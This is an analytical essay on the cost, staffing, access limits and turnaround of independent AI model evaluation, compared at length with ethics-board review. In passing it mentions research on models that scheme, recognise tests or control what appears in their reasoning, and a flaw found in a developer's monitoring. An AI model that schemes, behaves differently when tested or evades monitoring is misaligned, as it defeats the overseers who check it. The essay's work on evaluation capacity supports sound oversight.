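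Security adds work for both the developer and the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues list vetting, company-managed devices, supervised workspaces and escorted access, all of which take time from the developer's engineers, lawyers and managers. They expect much of this to overlap with the routine for new employees. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets also needs good security of its own before it starts its first review. METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for public models and later probed its public infrastructure. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

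Writing the report comes last, and the time it takes is easy to underestimate. Apollo Research plans two public reports from its pilot, and OpenAI may request redactions from both. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. A team of six would then produce at least one report for every 18 person-months of work, and negotiating the wording would leave it less time to investigate.

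### What an IRB spends on each protocol

An IRB's review of a protocol is not much easier to price. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* lists salaries, fees, office space, training and accreditation among the direct costs. A board's budget doesn't include the time researchers spend preparing the submission, or the time and effort participants spend understanding complicated consent forms. A cheaper board could therefore make research more expensive overall, for instance by leaving investigators to do paperwork that its staff used to do.

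Figures for review fees are easier to find than figures for what a review costs. *Health Research Ethics Committees in South Africa 12 years into democracy* surveyed 12 committees about their work in 2002. The median committee reviewed 135 protocols that year, and the range was 30 to 360. Four committees charged nothing, and the other eight charged about $415 on average. *How ethics committees and requirements are structuring health research in the Philippines* found from interviews that fees there mostly ran from $416 to $1,040 per application and could reach $1,664. Some Philippine university boards waive the fee for their own staff and students.

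These fees are a poor guide to what a review costs. When a board charges nothing, somebody else is paying for its staff and office, and a board that charges $1,000 may be making a profit or covering only half its expenses. The figures also come from two countries where salaries are very different from those in the United States, and the South African ones are more than twenty years old.

For American boards, the studies to consult are Sugarman and colleagues (2005), which covers costs at academic medical centres, and Wagner, Cruz and Chadwick (2004), which covers economies of scale (the fall in average cost as volume rises). Both came out well before federal rules made review by a single IRB the standard for most multi-site studies, so a planner would have to adjust their figures for that change as well as for inflation.

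A single IRB also makes it harder to say what one protocol costs to review. *How many sites should an orthopedic trauma prospective multicenter trial have?* models the cost of running trials at different numbers of hospitals and includes single-IRB costs in the cost of each site. Those costs were the only input the researchers could not take from their own records, because none of the completed trials behind the model had used a single IRB. Counting them per site still makes sense, because a board reviewing one protocol for 20 hospitals has some work to do for each hospital.

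### Fixed costs and the number of reviews

A board pays for its office, software and core staff even in a year with few submissions. Economists separate these fixed costs from the variable costs of each extra review. If F is the fixed cost per year, n the number of reviews and v the variable cost of each, then

average cost = F/n + v

This example uses the three volumes in the South African survey and assumes hypothetical costs for each committee of a fixed $100,000 a year plus $300 per protocol.

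| Protocols a year | F/n | v | Average cost | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $3,333 | $300 | $3,633 | 92% |
| 135 | $741 | $300 | $1,041 | 71% |
| 360 | $278 | $300 | $578 | 48% |

Increasing the number of protocols from 30 to 135 a year lowers the average cost by about $2,600, but increasing it further to 360 lowers it by only about $460 more. The average can never fall below v, so most of the savings come from the first increases in volume. The example also shows why a fee is a poor guide to cost. A fee of $415 would cover the full cost only at about 870 protocols a year, more than twice as many as the busiest committee reviewed.

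Fixed costs stay fixed only up to a certain number of protocols. The South African committees reviewed an average of 12 protocols per meeting, so 135 protocols would take about 11 meetings and 360 would take 30. At some point the members will refuse to meet more often and the institution will have to set up a second panel, which raises F and pushes the average cost back up. A planner who extends the curve past that point will overestimate the savings.

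The same formula works for AI evaluation, but some of the costs are fixed only for one developer. A benchmark, its human comparison runs and the evaluator's own security can serve reviews of any company. Contracts, vetting and knowledge of internal systems mostly serve one. Running the model, reading transcripts, interviewing staff and writing the report happen again every time. If D is the yearly cost of working with one developer and m the number of reviews there each year, then

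average cost = F/n + D/m + v

Suppose F is $2 million, D is $200,000 and v is $100,000. An evaluator that does 20 reviews a year, five at each of four developers, spends an average of $240,000 per review ($100,000 + $40,000 + $100,000). If each review is at a different developer, the average rises to $400,000. Volume alone doesn't make reviews cheap, because the evaluator has to negotiate with each new developer and learn its systems. Contract templates, which Charnock and colleagues recommend, would reduce D.

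### How quickly tests go out of date

The formula treats F as a yearly cost, but a test suite is bought once, so its yearly cost depends on how long it stays useful. An evaluator that spends $1.2 million on a suite, does ten reviews a year and spends another $100,000 on each will pay $140,000 per review if the suite lasts three years, $220,000 if it lasts one year, and $340,000 if it lasts six months. To get back to $140,000 with a six-month suite, the evaluator would have to do 60 reviews a year.

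METR's time-horizon tasks suggest that a test suite stays useful for not much more than a year. METR published the method in March 2025. By November, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), frontier models could already complete many of the tasks, most of which take people eight hours or less, and staff were building longer ones. In June 2026, about fifteen months after publication, METR could not get a robust time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. One test suite is limited evidence for a general rule, and the tasks probably still work for weaker models.

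Tests can stop being useful for reasons other than becoming too easy. If all the models score 95% on a benchmark, developers may have trained on it, Cisco's chief AI scientist Amin Karbasi told Axios. Cisco had built its own benchmark because it had no better way to measure its new security models. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan worries about cheating and about models that recognise tests, and longer tasks solve neither problem. Tests based on unpublished vulnerabilities may lose their usefulness fastest, since a $100,000 task loses much of its value as soon as someone publishes the flaw.

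This is much less of a problem for IRBs. The Common Rule went from 1991 to 2017 without a major revision, so boards could spread the cost of training and standard forms over many years. Some of an AI evaluator's tools may also last. The checklist METR sent to Anthropic in 2025 was similar to one it had already used for GPT-5, and questions about how a company trains and monitors its models don't become easier when the models improve. An evaluator could reasonably spread the cost of a capability test over about a year and the cost of a questionnaire over several. An evaluator that mainly runs capability tests will then have a much higher yearly fixed cost than one that mainly reviews documents, even if both employ the same number of people.

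## Finding what limits the supply of evaluators

Funders have promised enough money for many more reviews than evaluators now carry out, so something else may be scarce. It could be skilled people, computing, time before a model's release, or access to models and records that only the developer can give. One test is to imagine giving evaluators more of one of these and nothing else. If they would finish no more reviews, that resource isn't the bottleneck.

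### Who can do the work

METR's website lists 25 technical staff and 7 people in operations, besides its leaders and policy staff. Its total staff was 35 in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which relays a Business Insider story. METR reported an annual operating budget of about $8.2 million in 2025, according to *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry on the charity-data site Impala.

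Those 35 people also do work other than reviews. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, lists the assessment of four companies, the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and reviews of companies' own risk assessments. In the same months METR surveyed how far AI was automating AI research, studied whether models can control what appears in their reasoning, and released Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a large scale, which at least one government unit now uses.

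Apollo Research is also partly a research group. In May it had three people in San Francisco and wanted at least ten there by the end of the year, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). Evaluating current models was its second priority, after research on whether and how future models will scheme. The six people it is sending to OpenAI are therefore a better guide to its review capacity than its total headcount would be.

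The same goes for Transluce, SecureBio and the two main government bodies, the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. A planner should ask each of them how many people do reviews and in which risk areas. The risk areas matter because SecureBio's biologists, for example, could not take over Transluce's work on tests for deception. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* also reports that CAISI has a new director, Chris Fall.

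Large consultancies have far more employees than any of these. Accenture already works with Anthropic, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations look only at performance and ignore, for instance, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its responses to prompts vary. Syphard has a service to sell, but his examples also show what kind of work his clients want. Checking whether a model writes secure code is useful, but it is quite different from checking whether the model tries to undermine its own training.

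Other organisations are interested in auditing. Brundage and colleagues include staff of the research institute AVERI, the AI Underwriting Company and the product-testing company UL Solutions, but this is little evidence of how many audits those organisations could do. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors without all the necessary expertise could subcontract or form consortia. This would help small specialist groups but would not create more specialists.

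### Outside tests in developers' system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), counts evaluations instead of evaluators. The researchers identified who carried out each evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models, and who funded those evaluators. Of the 519 evaluations they mapped, 68% were internal. That leaves about 166 others, or just over two per card.

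The same outside evaluators appeared in different developers' cards, so the 166 evaluations came from far fewer organisations. Some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. Most of the evaluators' funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. This makes the supply fragile, because one funder's change of plan could shrink several evaluators at once.

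The 68% is a share of mentions, so it is a poor measure of how much work outsiders did. A week of testing through an interface and a four-month investigation each count once. Developers also choose what goes into a system card, and evaluators choose which funders to name. A company-wide assessment may not appear in any card, and an evaluation that a developer stopped before publication will not appear either. Nobody can tell whether these gaps raise or lower the figure, since developers presumably leave out many internal tests as well.

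Better reporting would fix some of this. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluation reports disclose six kinds of information, including who the auditor was and what resources it could access. If developers followed that template, a later mapping study could compare the depth of the evaluations as well as their number.

System cards also miss much of the outside work on models that are already public. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 third-party sources on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial. Outside evaluators are evidently not rare where they can work without a developer's invitation. But many people who can measure bias in a public chatbot have never tested a model for sabotage, so the 248 sources are only weak evidence that lack of access is what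 limits other kinds of evaluation.

### Skilled people and money

METR's head, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the biggest bottleneck was people. She would like to make the team many times larger and said METR could now raise the money, but there were too few suitable candidates. METR was offering up to $503,000 a year at the time. Her statement is more believable because METR is a charity that relies on donations and would normally ask for more money.

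In a fundraising post under the username elizabethbarnes, she also said that growing the team was METR's central constraint, but that fundraising limited recruitment somewhat because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. The two statements are easy to reconcile if she wrote the post before METR's recent success in raising money.

Apollo Research (2024) had the opposite problem two years ago. It had hired five people in six months, and its first-choice candidates had accepted every offer, but its leaders were spending a lot of time on fundraising. It wanted recurring commitments of at least $1 million from philanthropic funders and had not found them. More money would probably have allowed Apollo to add staff quite quickly at the end of 2024.

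A commentary in Fortune (2026) disagrees with Barnes. It accepts that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the developers, but argues that technical talent isn't what's lacking, citing organisations like METR. The existence of these organisations shows that outsiders can do good work, but not that there are enough people outside the developers who can, and Barnes is better placed to know how many good applicants METR gets.

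The developers' own staff are the most obvious source of recruits. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August and announced that he would join METR (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). Each such move adds an experienced person to independent evaluation but takes one away from a developer's internal safety work, so the total number of people checking models stays the same. METR has also hired from PhD programmes and turned infrastructure contractors into employees. These routes enlarge the field, but new recruits need time to learn the work. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence called for a proper talent pipeline at a 2024 workshop.

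Headcounts also don't show differences in skill. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* distinguishes producing evidence, for instance by attacking a company's security, from judging what all the evidence implies about risk. The two probably need very different people, and according to the essay, there is little benefit in putting them in the same organisation. A field could have plenty of good testers and still lack people who can read a developer's 100-page risk argument and find its weak step.

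Pay on this scale also changes the earlier budget, which assumed $300,000 a year for each evaluator, including overheads. In September, METR advertised for a cyberforensics specialist at $402,048 to $578,583, according to *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a scathing blog post about the organisation. At $600,000 a year per evaluator, including overheads, the 15 standing teams in the earlier example would cost $54 million a year instead of $27 million. METR's $71 million in commitments would still pay for 35 such evaluators for more than three years.

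Other independent groups have raised large sums too. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October, compared with $8.5 million in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Support Us*. But not every evaluator has a funder like that. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropic support is unpredictable and insufficient for a large system of evaluators, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund. Some evaluators can't take the money on offer. METR refuses funding from frontier AI companies and donations from their employees, so Anthropic's planned billion dollars won't help METR pay its staff.

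### Computing, time and access

Computing can cost more than people. METR and Redwood Research used roughly $400,000 in credits that OpenAI donated for their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to Ottenheimer, who takes the figure from METR's own report. At $25,000 per person-month, the three investigators' six days on site cost about $22,500, so the computing cost nearly eighteen times as much. (They also worked on it elsewhere, which would narrow the gap.)

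An evaluator with money can buy the computing power to test public models. Epoch AI, for example, received $600,000 for that purpose in July. For an unreleased model, the developer's usage caps limit how much testing an evaluator can do.

Axios reported in July 2026 that testers who had to share a connection quickly reached its cap, and that some had only days before release instead of weeks. The testers were anonymous, and Axios gave no figures for how common these problems were. METR's dated cases also show a shorter testing period, from about four weeks with GPT-5 in 2025 to ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, but two models from different companies are weak evidence of a trend.

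Short windows and shared connections multiply each other. If a connection allows Q task attempts a day, k evaluators share it equally and testing lasts d days, then

attempts per evaluator = Q × d / k

Suppose Q is 2,000. One evaluator with sole use of the connection for 20 days can make 40,000 attempts, or 400 on each of 100 tasks. If four evaluators share it for five days, each can make 2,500 attempts, or 25 per task. Each would get a sixteenth of the data, and hiring more staff wouldn't increase it.

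Evaluators can save some time by preparing early, as AISI does, or by testing an unfinished version. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes how outside organisations tested early snapshots of an Anthropic model and sent the company summaries of their findings. Anthropic then compared those findings with its own investigations of the snapshots and the final versions. Testing snapshots gives outsiders an earlier start, but the public has to rely on the developer to find out whether a problem remained in the released model.

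Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks were all "downstream" of a single problem: developers give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. This explains the time and connection limits, which a developer can lift whenever it likes, better than it explains the cost of benchmarks, because a developer's goodwill won't make unpublished software vulnerabilities any cheaper.

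The written commitments leave developers a lot of discretion. In its safety framework, OpenAI promises outside evaluation only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 25% on this criterion. An evaluator can't plan a year's work around such a promise, because the developer decides whether and when to hold a review.

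Even evaluators working on site may get less access than they need. Ottenheimer says that in the Hugging Face investigation, the first two visits relied on 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion, and the full set arrived only on the third visit. OpenAI's November pilots are also much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz also thinks the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge, but he approves of the evaluators OpenAI chose and of what they will investigate. Apollo Research secured the right to disclose the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, so the public should at least learn what its six people could not see.

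Legislation could make some access compulsory. Charnock and colleagues point out that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to commission an independent third-party audit of their compliance with the law every year. That would guarantee one annual audit per developer, though a narrow one. Several speakers at the 2024 workshop wanted "safe harbors", rules that shield good-faith researchers from legal liability. These would let more people test public models without asking the developer first, but would not give them access to unreleased models or a company's internal records.

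### The 2024 dispute over evaluators and access

Employees of Anthropic and METR argued about the main bottleneck in 2024, when far fewer people were doing this work. Critics wanted Anthropic to commit to strong outside audits. An Anthropic employee replied that he knew of no third party that could carry one out, so leaving audits out of the company's policy did not show a lack of ambition. Anthropic had promised to ask outside experts for feedback on its reports and to fund new evaluators.

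In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described its work on them as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements. The Anthropic employee took this as evidence that no auditor existed. One critic answered that METR had also complained of having too little access for a proper evaluation, a problem a developer could fix.

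A METR employee then took a position between the two, saying that METR was somewhat short of capacity and could not promise thorough evaluations for every top developer at short notice. But the employee thought developers' unwillingness to share access and information was the bigger bottleneck, especially for work that needed little labour from METR, such as commenting on a safety policy, going through a checklist of good practice or placing one observer inside a company.

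Since then, the METR employee's view has held up well for light work. METR has sent checklists to developers and reviewed their risk reports, and one of its employees found a serious flaw in Anthropic's monitoring within three weeks. None of this needed a large new workforce, but Anthropic did have to give METR access.

The Anthropic employee's doubts still apply to the most demanding audits. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, from audits that rely heavily on information from the company to audits that can rule out materially significant deception by it. In January 2026 they judged that the best current practice reached only the first level and that the top two were not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. More access alone would not have made the top two feasible. The second level is within reach and mostly requires more non-public information and less reliance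 on what the company says.

Whether access or staff is scarcer now seems to depend on the developer. At Anthropic, METR has employee-like access and Barnes wants more people. At OpenAI, evaluators have signed up for pilots with narrower access than they were promised. For most interface tests, the developer still sets the dates and the caps, so a bigger team could do little more.

### Estimating how many reviews are possible

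If evaluators employ S people, who spend a share t of their time on reviews, and each review takes p person-months, then

reviews per year = S × t × 12 / p

If 100 staff spend 60% of their time on reviews and each review takes 24 person-months, they can complete 100 × 0.6 × 12 / 24 = 30 reviews a year. This is equivalent to ten full-time teams of six, each finishing a review every four months.

The earlier example of 120 reviews a year would therefore need 400 staff at this depth. If each review took six person-months, 100 staff could do all 120. The share of staff time spent on reviews matters just as much, and 60% may be too high for organisations that also do research. METR's six people at Anthropic make up about 17% of its staff. METR also does other reviews, so a planner might reasonably try 30%, which would halve the output of 100 staff at the original depth from 30 reviews a year to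 15.

The formula also treats all staff as interchangeable. Suppose only 10 of the 100 can assess biological risks. They can complete three reviews a year at this depth, so if every release needs a biological review, the staff can fully review only three releases a year. Hiring more cybersecurity specialists would raise the total number of reviews but not that limit.

None of this counts if developers won't let the teams in. For embedded reviews, the limit on access is

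places per year = developers × teams each hosts at once × 12 / months per review

The number of completed reviews can't exceed the smaller of the two results. The table assumes four-month reviews by teams of six and, as before, 60% of staff time.

| Staff | Developers taking part | Teams each hosts | Reviews staff could do | Places available | Reviews completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 30 | 45 | 30 |
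| 100 | 5 | 1 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| 200 | 5 | 3 | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 60 | 15 | 15 |

If five developers each host three teams, the number of evaluators is the limit. Doubling it from 100 to 200 raises the total from 30 to 45, at which point all the places are filled. If each developer hosts only one team, half of the 100 evaluators' review time goes unused, and hiring another 100 would not raise the total. Money spent on recruitment would then be wasted unless developers or a law created more places.

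A planner can find out which case applies by asking evaluators how often they turn down invitations and how often they have a team ready but no invitation. Similarly, the METR employee suggested in 2024 that if a developer had a formal arrangement with METR and an evaluation didn't happen because METR was too busy, both sides should say publicly that the developer had done its part. A few years of such notices would show whether the field was short of people or of invitations.

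## Managing workload and turnaround time

A team that can complete 30 reviews a year can't take on 30 and return them all promptly, because cases arrive irregularly and some take much longer than expected. Without spare capacity, its backlog will keep growing. Turnaround time, measured from a case's submission to the reviewer's decision or report, depends heavily on how much spare capacity the team has.

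### Why waits grow near full load

The simplest queue formula describes one team that takes cases one at a time, in order of arrival. If the team can complete m reviews a month and a new cases arrive each month, the average turnaround time in months is

W = 1 / (m − a)

W includes both the wait and the review. The table shows the result for a team that can complete one review a month (m = 1). Utilisation (a/m) is the share of capacity that incoming work takes up.

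| New cases a month | Utilisation | Average turnaround | Of which waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 months | 1 month |
| 0.8 | 80% | 5 months | 4 months |
| 0.9 | 90% | 10 months | 9 months |
| 0.95 | 95% | 20 months | 19 months |

Raising the load from 80% to 90% adds only one case every ten months but doubles the average turnaround, because a team can't save up unused time. Idle days in March don't help when two cases arrive together in April, and the team can clear the backlog only with time that new cases don't need. A backlog of one month's work takes an average of two months to clear at 50% load and ten months at 90%.

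By the same arithmetic, a little extra capacity greatly shortens turnaround for a busy team. Raising m from 1 to 1.1 cuts the average turnaround from ten months to five when 0.9 cases arrive a month, but only from two months to about 1.7 when 0.5 cases arrive a month.

The formula is exact only under strict assumptions. Cases must arrive at random and independently of each other, at a steady average rate that is below m. The length of reviews must follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review instead took exactly a month, the average turnaround at 90% would be 5.5 months. If developers timed their releases to match their rivals', cases would bunch together and waits would be longer. The exact figures are therefore rough, but waits rise steeply near full load under all but the most regular conditions. (Several teams sharing one queue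 also wait less than the formula suggests, which matters for the later choice between concentrated and distributed evaluators.)

The formula also assumes that nobody leaves the queue, but a developer that gets tired of waiting can release its model before the review is finished. An overloaded AI evaluator may have no long waits, only reviews that it cut short or never began, so a short average turnaround doesn't prove that it has spare capacity.

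### What overload did to IRBs

Researchers often waited a long time for IRB decisions, but the boards also coped with overload by spending less time on each case. The best-known account, *Institutional Review Boards: A Time for Reform* (1998), by the Inspector General of the US health department, drew on visits to boards at six academic health centres and information from representatives of about 75 boards. The centres reported that initial reviews had risen by an average of 42% in five years, and some boards were reviewing more than 2,000 protocols. Staffing and budgets had not changed at many boards.

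The centres' most recent board meetings typically lasted about two and a half hours. The average agenda had 18 initial reviews, 9 expedited reviews (the shorter kind for low-risk studies), 43 amendments to protocols and 21 reports of harm to participants. That allowed about eight minutes for each new study if the board did nothing else, or less than two minutes for each of the 91 items. Many boards relied on one or more members to read a protocol beforehand and summarise it for the others. At some, the rest of the board discussed the protocol little or not at all unless one of those members raised a concern.

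Studies already under way got even less attention. At one meeting, the board approved several annual reviews and amendments in the last 15 minutes. One board member said he read the summaries during the meeting to see whether any patient had died, and if none had, he generally asked no questions. The queue formula treats m as fixed, but a board under pressure can raise m by reading less carefully, which makes its turnaround times look better than they should.

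The Inspector General did not audit individual boards or claim that participants were suffering widespread harm. Two of the organisations that commented on the drafts, one representing medical colleges, found some of the wording alarmist. The six centres were also among the most heavily funded in the country, so their workload was not typical. But small boards had problems too. *Final Report on Low-Volume Institutional Review Boards* (Brown, 1998) found them short of resources even though their workload had risen only slightly. Nearly two years later, the government had carried out few of the recommendations, according to CancerNetwork's *Inspector General Office Report Finds Little Progress IRB System Reform*.

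Catania and colleagues surveyed the workload and membership of American review organisations in 2008, and the accreditation body AAHRPP has since published regular figures. In 2021, the median accredited academic organisation had 1,721 active studies and 9.5 staff, or about 181 studies per staff member (AAHRPP, 2022). The ratio was about 90 in organisations with up to 500 studies and 262 in those with more than 4,000. Big offices may be more efficient or just more heavily loaded, and we can't tell which from the ratio because a survey that needed only a quick exemption counts the same as a drug trial.

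In AAHRPP's figures, the median time from a complete submission to review by the full board was 14 days, and the median time to approval was 43.5 days. *Data driven*, an article on an earlier set of the accreditor's figures, gives averages of 25 days and nearly 49 days for 2009. Boards seem to review new studies sooner than they used to, although approval takes almost as long. The comparison is rough because averages and medians can differ a lot. Boards spend much of the time between the meeting and approval waiting for investigators to reply.

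### Workload and delay on five campuses

The most detailed evidence on what slows boards down comes from five University of California campuses. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) analysed 807 drug and medical device trials that the campuses' boards received and approved in 2014. The researchers divided approval time into an administrative stage, before the protocol went to a committee, and a committee stage. To compare the offices fairly, they used only the 205 phase 3 (large, late-stage) trials that ran at several sites.

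Campuses with more protocols per full-time staff member took longer both at the administrative stage and overall. Campuses where a larger share of staff had a professional certification were faster. Accreditation of the whole programme made no difference. These results fit the queue formula, but staffing is a feature of the campus, so the comparison is between five offices that may have differed in other ways. The researchers did not control for differences in research volume between campuses or try to work out how many staff would be best.

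Three of the 15 committees produced 82% of the unusually long committee reviews, although they handled only 30% of the studies. Their median review took 57 days, compared with 28.5 for the other 12. Caligiuri and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including heavier workloads, members who asked for more information because they didn't know the medical field, and members who competed to find errors. They did not test these explanations. More staff would help with heavy workloads, but not with members competing to find errors. The study also did not measure the quality of reviews, so the slow committees may have been more careful.

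The median approval time fell from 103 days in the first quarter to 62 in the third, the study's most encouraging result. Throughout the study, the five directors received monthly reports on the number of cases and on errors in their data. The researchers credit this frequent feedback, but they had no control group, and the way they selected trials probably explains part of the fall. They counted only trials approved by the end of December, so a trial submitted in January had almost a year to be approved, while one submitted at the end of September had three months. The slowest of the later trials were therefore left out, which would have lowered the median even if nobody had worked faster.

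The evidence for adding staff is similarly suggestive. The University of Southern California's *HRPP Five Year Analysis* (2024) reports that the university increased its review staff from 17 to 23, or by 35%, over five years, while the time from submission to approval fell by an average of 23%. In the queue formula, 35% more capacity would cut the turnaround of a team at 90% load by nearly 80%. The actual drop may have been smaller because submissions grew, because the office was never so close to full load, or because much of the approval time had nothing to do with a shortage of staff.

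### Where the time goes

A study under ethics review can spend more time outside the review board's office than in it. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013) followed STAR-2, a low-risk study in which nurses at 14 hospitals recorded small operational problems during their shifts. The coordinating centre sent every hospital a kit with a standard protocol, a consent form and model answers to the questions on the board application.

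Even so, the hospitals took an average of 45 business days to submit the study, their boards took 14 to approve it, and the hospitals took another 30 to start. The boards accounted for about 16% of the 89-day total. Two hospitals submitted late because of competing demands such as accreditation visits. Excluding those two, the average time to submit was 33 days, still more than twice the boards' time.

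STAR-2 was easy for the boards to review. Twelve of the 14 hospitals used expedited review, and no board required changes to the protocol. The hospitals also received the kit on the same day but started in three waves, so those in the later waves had less reason to hurry. A risky drug trial would take longer to review.

Mount Sinai's *IRB Annual Dashboard 2025* separates the time studies spend with the ethics office from the time they spend elsewhere. New studies that went to the full board averaged 93 days, 44 with the office and 49 with the study team, the sponsor or other reviewers. For expedited studies, the office cut its time from 43 days to 26 in a year. The time spent elsewhere stayed at 38 days, so the office's 40% reduction shortened the whole process by only 21%.

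The other reviewers can cause much of the delay. A trial may also need approval from a biosafety committee, for instance, or an analysis of which costs the hospital can bill to insurers. Caligiuri and colleagues found that trials with more of these ancillary reviews took longer to approve. On three campuses, 15% of trials needed at least three such reviews, and the median approval time was 58 days. On the other two, half of the trials did, and the median was 85 days. The difference also appeared among the large multi-site trials, which suggests that the campuses interpreted the same policies differently. Clearer rules about when a trial needs an extra review might therefore save more time than speeding up the board.

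But in some places the board does account for most of the delay. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* reports that full-board studies took a median of 22 days in the third quarter of 2026, with medians of 21 days in the board's office and one in the investigator's. Hiring more reviewers could help much more there than at Mount Sinai.

Some applicants give up for reasons that have little to do with the board. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* (Lopez-Baron, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) surveyed hospitals in poorer countries that had sought approval to join PARITY, an unfunded study of critically ill children. Of 91 hospitals, 46 got approval and finished collecting data. Typical approval times were similar for the hospitals that took part (35 days) and those that didn't (32 days). The hospitals that dropped out rated lack of time as the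 biggest barrier, ahead of ethics approval, but fewer than half of them answered the survey.

For each review, an AI evaluator should record the dates when the developer first asked for it, the two sides signed a contract, testers got working access, testing ended, and the developer approved the text of the report. Without these dates, an evaluator might hire more testers to fix a delay caused mostly by the developer's legal department.

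### Keeping some capacity spare

The queue formula can also show how much work a team should accept. To keep the average turnaround at W months, the team needs spare capacity of 1/W reviews a month:

a = m − 1/W

A team that can do two reviews a month and wants an average turnaround of one month should accept only one a month, or half its capacity. Even then, 37% of its reviews would take longer than a month. To finish 90% of them within a month, it would need spare capacity of about 2.3 reviews a month, so it would have to be able to do 3.3 a month while accepting only one. It would need less capacity if the reviews were more uniform, but still much more to finish nearly all of them within a month than to average a month.

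Spare capacity is expensive. If a person-month costs $25,000, as assumed earlier, a review that takes one person a month costs about $28,000 in salary when that person is busy 90% of the time, and $50,000 when they are busy 50% of the time. The extra $22,000 cuts the average turnaround from ten months to two. This is probably worth the money if the result can affect whether a developer releases a dangerous model, because a report that arrives eight months late can't inform the decision.

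Evaluators can recover much of the cost of spare capacity by giving staff work they can put down when a case arrives, such as building tests or doing research. This fails if the other work gets its own deadlines, or if a funder sees the slack and asks for more reviews. Spare capacity also helps only if the free staff have the right expertise and the developer gives them enough access.

### Deadlines that don't produce shallow reviews

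With a deadline, everyone knows when to expect a result. In 2024, Florida State University's committee for research on animals set goals of less than 37 days for protocols reviewed by the full committee and less than 30 for those reviewed by a designated member, according to the university's *ACUC Review Time Data*. The university also reports the committee's own time separately from the total, which depends partly on how fast researchers reply.

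Deadlines don't add capacity, however. The US Food and Drug Administration has target dates for its decisions on new drugs. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* reports that the median time for novel drugs stayed close to the timetable in 2024, at 11.7 months, while the number of missed dates grew. Missing a date can be better than cutting the review short. Suppose two models arrive on the same day, each needs four weeks of a team's full attention, and both reports are due in four weeks. The team can meet both deadlines only by doing half the planned work on each, much as the overloaded IRBs fitted more protocols into meetings of the same length.

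In AI testing, this kind of shortcut tends to make a model look safer than it is. A tester who gives a model fewer attempts, or spends less time finding the best way to prompt it, is more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one the model doesn't have. So an evaluator with a deadline also needs a minimum list of tests, agreed before the work starts. If it runs out of time, it should publish what it has, list the tests it didn't finish and call the review incomplete. Even under this rule, the developer can release the model anyway and mention only that an outside evaluator tested it.

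The developer and evaluator must also agree on when the review clock stops. If it keeps running while the evaluator waits for information, the developer can use up the review period by answering slowly. If it stops for every question, an evaluator that is behind schedule can gain time by asking a trivial one. Stopping the clock only for items on a list agreed in advance would limit both tactics. For short tests, a guaranteed period of working access, such as 20 business days, may be more useful than a due date, because any delay in setting up the connection then moves the end date instead of reducing the testing time.

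### Starting early and working in parallel

Some of the work can happen before a case is submitted. In *IRB Metrics*, Brigham Young University tells researchers that submissions peak in March, April and September, and encourages them to apply well ahead. AI developers could similarly give evaluators provisional release dates, sign contracts and vet staff months before a model is ready. STAR-2 suggests that such preparation can take longer than the review itself, and that templates alone don't get people to start it.

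Booking review slots could also smooth out arrivals. If one case arrived every month and took exactly a month, a team could work at full capacity with no waiting. But release dates slip. A developer that misses its slot leaves the team idle and then competes with the next developer for the following slot, so evaluators need a rule for late cases, such as sending them to the back of the queue. Testing early can increase the total work, because the model may change before release. An evaluator that tests a version from six weeks before release has to repeat at least some of the tests on the final version. Early submission works best for contracts, questionnaires and documents about the developer's procedures, which change less than the model does.

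Running reviews in parallel saves time without adding much work. Caligiuri and colleagues list the choice between parallel and sequential ancillary reviews among the campus policies that may affect delays, although they did not measure its effect. Suppose a model needs four reviews that take two, three, three and six weeks. The reviews would take 14 weeks in sequence but only six in parallel. Once they run in parallel, the total can be shortened only by speeding up the six-week review.

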